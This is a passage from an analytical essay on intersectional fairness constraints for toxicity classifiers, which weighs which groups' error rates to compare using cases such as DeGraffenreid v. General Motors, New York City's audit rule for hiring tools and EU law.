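A developer can protect some combinations without protecting all of them. For example, a developer could keep the within-axis constraints on the seven Jigsaw groups and add constraints on the four combinations of race and gender. With limits on both error rates, this would increase the number of conditions from 14 to 22. The combinations could share a reference rate calculated from all comments that mention both a race and a gender. This would catch the gerrymandered classifier described earlier, but it would not require error rates for race to match those for religion.

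The developer could choose the combinations in advance, based on known harms and the amount of data, or search for them during training as Němeček and colleagues did. A search can find unexpected problems, but it also tends to pick out groups that look extreme by chance. It would be safer to find candidates in one part of the data and confirm them in another before adding a constraint.

The tolerance could also depend on the size of the group. At an FPR of 10%, adding the margin of error to a basic tolerance of 3 points gives about 4 points for a group with 2,000 harmless comments, 7 for one with 200 and 16 for one with 20. A 16-point tolerance would catch only serious failures, but a rule weighted by size might miss even those. None of the studies above trained a toxicity classifier with both within-axis constraints and constraints on selected intersections, so it is unknown how much this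 combination would reduce accuracy.

Some combinations are too rare for any of these designs. At the rates in the Jigsaw data, a developer would need more than five million comments to find 380 harmless ones about black Jewish women. It takes less work to write test sentences that name the combination, as HateCheck does for single groups. A few hundred templates would be enough to reveal a large gap, at least on simple sentences.

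## Which groups ought to be compared with which

The classifier in the earlier four-group example treated black people and white people almost alike, but was 14 points more likely to flag a harmless comment about race than one about gender. An experiment can measure that gap and what is lost by closing it, but can't show whether the gap is unfair, because that depends on what makes unequal treatment wrong.

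### Unequal treatment on the same ground

Discrimination usually means treating someone worse than others because of a particular characteristic. A black applicant who complains of race discrimination claims that a white applicant would have been treated better, and the employer's treatment of women is irrelevant to that claim. On this understanding, the 14-point gap means the classifier does badly on a topic, as it might on comments about war, and not that it discriminates against anyone.

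Counterfactual fairness makes the idea more precise. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe it as requiring a prediction to stay the same when a person's protected attribute changes in a causally consistent way. Someone who is black could have been white, with much else unchanged, but "female" is not an alternative to "black", since a person has both a race and a gender. Wang and Song swapped "women" for "Muslims" in a test sentence, but that compares two sentences rather than two versions of one person.

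Individual fairness, which requires similar outcomes for similar cases, can support the opposite conclusion. Popoola and Sheppard give the condition as

distance(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L × distance(x, x′),

where f(x) is the outcome for case x and L is a constant. If the only relevant difference between comments is how toxic they are, two equally harmless comments are at distance 0 and must get the same score, whether they are about race or gender. If the developer counts the topic as a relevant difference and puts the comments at distance 0.2, their scores may differ by 0.2 when L is 1. The formula doesn't say which distance is right, so the original disagreement comes back as a disagreement about similarity.

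A classifier can also meet a within-axis constraint by having equal error rates across races and still treat the races differently. It might flag harmless comments about black people because they contain the word "black", and flag equally many harmless comments about white people because they quote insults. Ferrara proposes testing for this by having a second program predict the group from explanations of the classifier's decisions. If the predictions are better than chance, the classifier is using different reasons for different groups.

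### The loss to the person silenced

The uniform view starts from the person whose harmless comment is removed. That person is no better off if the classifier removes harmless comments about white people just as often. This argument seems right, but it also applies to comments that mention no group, since a person who loses a harmless comment about taxes has lost the same thing. A developer can also equalize false positive rates (FPRs) by removing more harmless comments about the groups with lower rates, which silences more people. Concern for the person silenced therefore favors a ceiling on the FPR for every topic over equal rates.

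A better argument for comparing race with other topics is that some people write about race more than others do. Suppose that black writers mention race in 30% of their harmless comments and white writers in 10% (both figures are invented), and that the classifier wrongly flags 23% of harmless comments about race and 7% of other harmless comments, roughly as in the four-group example. It would wrongly flag 11.8% of harmless comments by black writers and 8.6% of those by white writers. This is a difference between races, so it matters even to someone who thinks groups should only be compared within the same axis. The within-axis constraint misses it because it groups comments by whom they mention, not by who wrote them.

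### Who bears each kind of error

A false positive mainly harms the author. It can also harm the people mentioned, if the comment defended them, and readers who would have learned something from it. A false negative mainly harms the people attacked and others in their group who read the comment. Other readers may leave the discussion.

The group labels in toxicity data therefore fit false negatives better than false positives. An abusive comment about Muslims mostly harms Muslims, so a higher false negative rate (FNR) for Muslims than for Christians means worse protection for one religious group than for another. This is close to the ordinary idea of discrimination, and it makes within-axis comparison a natural choice for the FNR. But anyone could have written a wrongly flagged comment about Muslims, so for the false positive rate (FPR) the groups are closer to topics than to victims, and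 the argument from the author's loss is stronger.

The division is inexact, since a black person who gets little protection from abuse also has a complaint that does not depend on how white people fare. But a developer can use a different comparison for each error rate, such as a within-axis standard for the FNR and a single ceiling for the FPR.

Equal error rates also mean different things for the two kinds of victim. The FPR is the risk that an author's harmless comment on the topic will be removed. A target's exposure to abuse depends on both the FNR and how much abuse people write. At the Jigsaw base rates, 1,000 comments about Muslims include 228 toxic ones, and 1,000 about Christians include 91. If the classifier misses half the toxic comments in each group, it lets through 114 about Muslims and about 45 about Christians. With an FPR of 5% for both groups, 13% of the comments left on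 the site about Muslims would be toxic, compared with 5% of those about Christians. A developer who cared most about exposure would want a lower FNR for Muslims, which neither a uniform nor a within-axis constraint requires.

### Black women at General Motors

No law discussed here settles which groups to compare in a toxicity filter. The American, New York City and European rules concern employment or discrimination in general, not content moderation, but they show how judges and legislators have chosen comparison groups.

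The best-known case concerns a General Motors car factory in St. Louis. According to the federal appeals decision in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (8th Cir. 1977), the company employed only one black woman there before 1970, as a janitor. It hired 137 black women as production workers in 1973. When a recession came, the company laid off its newest workers first, as its union agreement required. The January 1974 layoffs cut the workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378, but every black woman except the janitor lost her job.

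Five of the women sued on behalf of black women as a class. They relied mainly on Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans discrimination in employment. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc*, the district judge, Wangelin (1976), would not hear a claim that combined race and sex. As the Eighth Circuit quotes the ruling, the women could sue for "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both." The judge dismissed the sex claim partly because the company had hired women before the act took effect, although those women were white. The race claim was to join another lawsuit against the company. As in fairness gerrymandering, testing race and sex separately had hidden what happened to black women.

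The appeals court said it did not entirely agree with this reasoning, but it upheld the dismissal of the Title VII claims because the Supreme Court had just ruled that neutral seniority systems are lawful even if they prolong the effects of earlier discrimination. It sent other parts of the case back to the lower court. In 1980 another federal appeals court held that Title VII does protect black women, so the 1976 ruling is a poor guide to American law as a whole.

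In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), which made intersectionality a subject of legal theory, Crenshaw used the case to criticize what she called the "single-axis framework". In her account, courts had let white women's experience define sex discrimination and black men's experience define race discrimination, so black women were protected only where their experience matched one or the other. She added that white men who sue for reverse discrimination also bring a combined claim. If they had to split it, the employer could defeat the race claim by pointing to its good treatment of white women, and the sex claim by pointing to its good treatment of black men. Crenshaw had found no court that turned white men away for this reason.

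Another of her cases, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, shows what can go wrong when a court does look at black women separately. Between 1976 and 1979, black women held at most 2.2% of first-level supervisor jobs at the company and none of the jobs in the top five labor grades. The court would not let Moore represent all women because she had complained of discrimination as a black woman, so she could not use the company's figures for all women or all black employees. Her own group was so small that promoting two black women to supervisor would have brought it up to the expected number, and the court did not accept such a small shortfall as proof.

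The two cases together suggest that developers compare combined groups, such as black women, as well as single groups. Figures for black women can reveal what separate figures for women and black people hide, while the separate figures supply evidence when the data include few black women. However, Crenshaw's argument does not support a uniform standard, because she objects that courts overlooked black women, not that they failed to compare black people with women.

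Moore sued under the theory of disparate impact, which covers neutral practices that harm one group more than others. As Crenshaw summarizes the law of the time, the employer could defend the practice as a business necessity, and the employee could reply that a less discriminatory alternative existed. The same steps would apply to the hypothetical black writers whose comments about race are removed more often. The website's operator could argue that comments about race are harder to judge, and the writers could reply that better training data would make them easier to judge. Neither side would have to show that race and gender should have equal error rates.

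### New York City's audits of hiring tools

A New York City rule defines comparisons between groups numerically. The city's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using automated tools for hiring or promotion unless the tools have had a bias audit in the past year. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the nation. The details are in the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), and they took effect on July 5, 2023, according to the DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

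An auditor calculates each category's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool selects, and divides it by the highest rate of any category to get the impact ratio. The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The rule's example has 2,571 applicants, and a few of its categories show how the comparisons differ.

| Comparison | Category | Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio |
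|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men | 1,390 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Sex | Women | 1,181 | 47% | 0.98 |
| Race | White | 797 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Race | Black | 390 | 44% | 0.84 |
| Combination | White men | 412 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Combination | Black men | 226 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Combination | Black women | 164 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Combination | Native American women | 17 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

DCWP's rule compares groups within each axis and also compares combinations of race and gender. It therefore compares black women with white men, but never women with black people. This resembles the compromise of keeping the within-axis constraints and adding intersectional ones, except that DCWP uses the best-treated category as the reference instead of an average. The rule only requires employers to publish the ratios and sets no minimum for them.

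Small categories make comparisons unreliable here too. The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American women, and one more would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. Auditors may leave out a category with less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and publish its numbers. Leaving out Native American women would remove the example's only ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the federal guidelines mentioned earlier.

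A small category can also distort every other category's result by becoming the reference. In the rule's second example, which has 168 applicants, the top categories are Hispanic men and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, each with 75% scoring above the median. But the latter group has only four people. If all four had scored above the median instead of three, the reference would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75 without any change in their scores. The four men make up 2.4% of the data, which is too large a share to exclude.

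The calculation would not transfer well to classifying toxic comments. It compares how often a tool selects people rather than how often it is wrong, so a toxicity classifier that made no mistakes could still score badly.

Enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025, citing badly handled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. That may be changing, as in November the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from a department with more money and staff, and to list the automated hiring tools they use. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

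### European Union law

In 2016 the EU's highest court took a position close to the 1976 ruling. David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension. The pension scheme required members to have married or entered a civil partnership before they turned 60, but Ireland did not recognize civil partnerships until 2011, when Parris was already over 60. The court found no discrimination by age alone and none by sexual orientation alone, and held that combining the two grounds could not create a new category of discrimination.

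The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 goes further for pay. Its definition of discrimination includes intersectional discrimination, which is based on sex combined with another protected ground, such as ethnic origin, religion or disability. The definition doesn't cover combinations without sex, such as ethnic origin and religion. Member states had until June 7, 2026 to write the directive into national law. The provision does not oblige employers to collect data on grounds other than sex, so a worker can complain about a combination that the employer has no duty to measure. New York City, by contrast, requires the measurements but doesn't require a particular result.

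### Which intersections count

In the 1976 ruling, the court also warned against new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". That was a bad reason to reject a specific complaint from five women, but the number of possible groups does grow quickly. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) counted 2,592 combinations for Europe from three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. They left out age and thought the total was probably too low.

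Shortening the list by size conflicts with what Himmelreich and colleagues call minimal justice, the requirement that no standard be lower for some groups than for others, especially for groups with a history of disadvantage. The measure that Kearns and colleagues use fails this requirement because it gives small groups less weight. Himmelreich and colleagues add that such weighting rewards developers for not collecting data on small groups. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for a group with 1% of the data. The weighted gap is 0.7 points (70 × 0.01). If the developer collects more data on the group until it makes up 20%, and nothing else changes, the gap rises to 14 points. (The paper prints a tenth of that figure, apparently by mistake.)

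Another way to choose groups is by history and power. Foulds and colleagues base their definition on the idea that interlocking systems of power and oppression affect people along several dimensions at once. A combination of identities would then count if people have suffered because they belong to it, as black women at General Motors plainly had. The list would also depend on the setting. Himmelreich and colleagues cite discrimination against Hungarian Roma in housing and against French people of North African descent in employment. For a toxicity filter, the obvious candidates are combinations that people attack with slurs and stereotypes specific to them.

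Oppression seems a better guide than arithmetic for choosing groups, though people disagree about who is oppressed, and a list based on known abuse will miss abuse that nobody has studied. This criterion also leaves open whether white men should count. Crenshaw's point about reverse discrimination suggests that a court or developer who accepts combined claims from white men should accept such claims from everyone. Himmelreich and colleagues do not settle which intersections count either, since their proposal concerns how to treat a group once it is on the list.

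Like Mittelstadt and colleagues, they suggest setting a minimum for every group instead of comparing groups, but they also allow for chance. Write m for the model's measured performance on a group and n for the number of cases. The bounds on its true performance are

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n).

An "optimist" rates the model by the lowest upper bound among the groups, and a "pessimist" by the lowest lower bound. If a classifier correctly passes 90% of 210 harmless comments about black women, the bounds are about 87% and 93%. With 20 comments at the same 90% rate, they are 79% and 101%. The optimist then couldn't rule out perfect performance, even though the classifier had already made two mistakes, because the approximation works poorly for tiny groups. The pessimist's version gives the developer a clear reason to collect more data. Himmelreich and colleagues worried that the optimist's version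 would discourage this, but in tests on standard fairness datasets both ratings tended to rise as the training data grew.

A minimum of this kind fits the argument based on what a comment's author loses, because it protects each person's comment regardless of how others fare. It does not fit the ordinary idea of discrimination, because a classifier could meet a 90% minimum while wrongly flagging 9% of harmless comments about black people and 1% of those about white people. Someone who objects to both wrongful flagging and unequal treatment would need a ceiling on false alarms for every topic and a limit on the differences between groups on the same axis.
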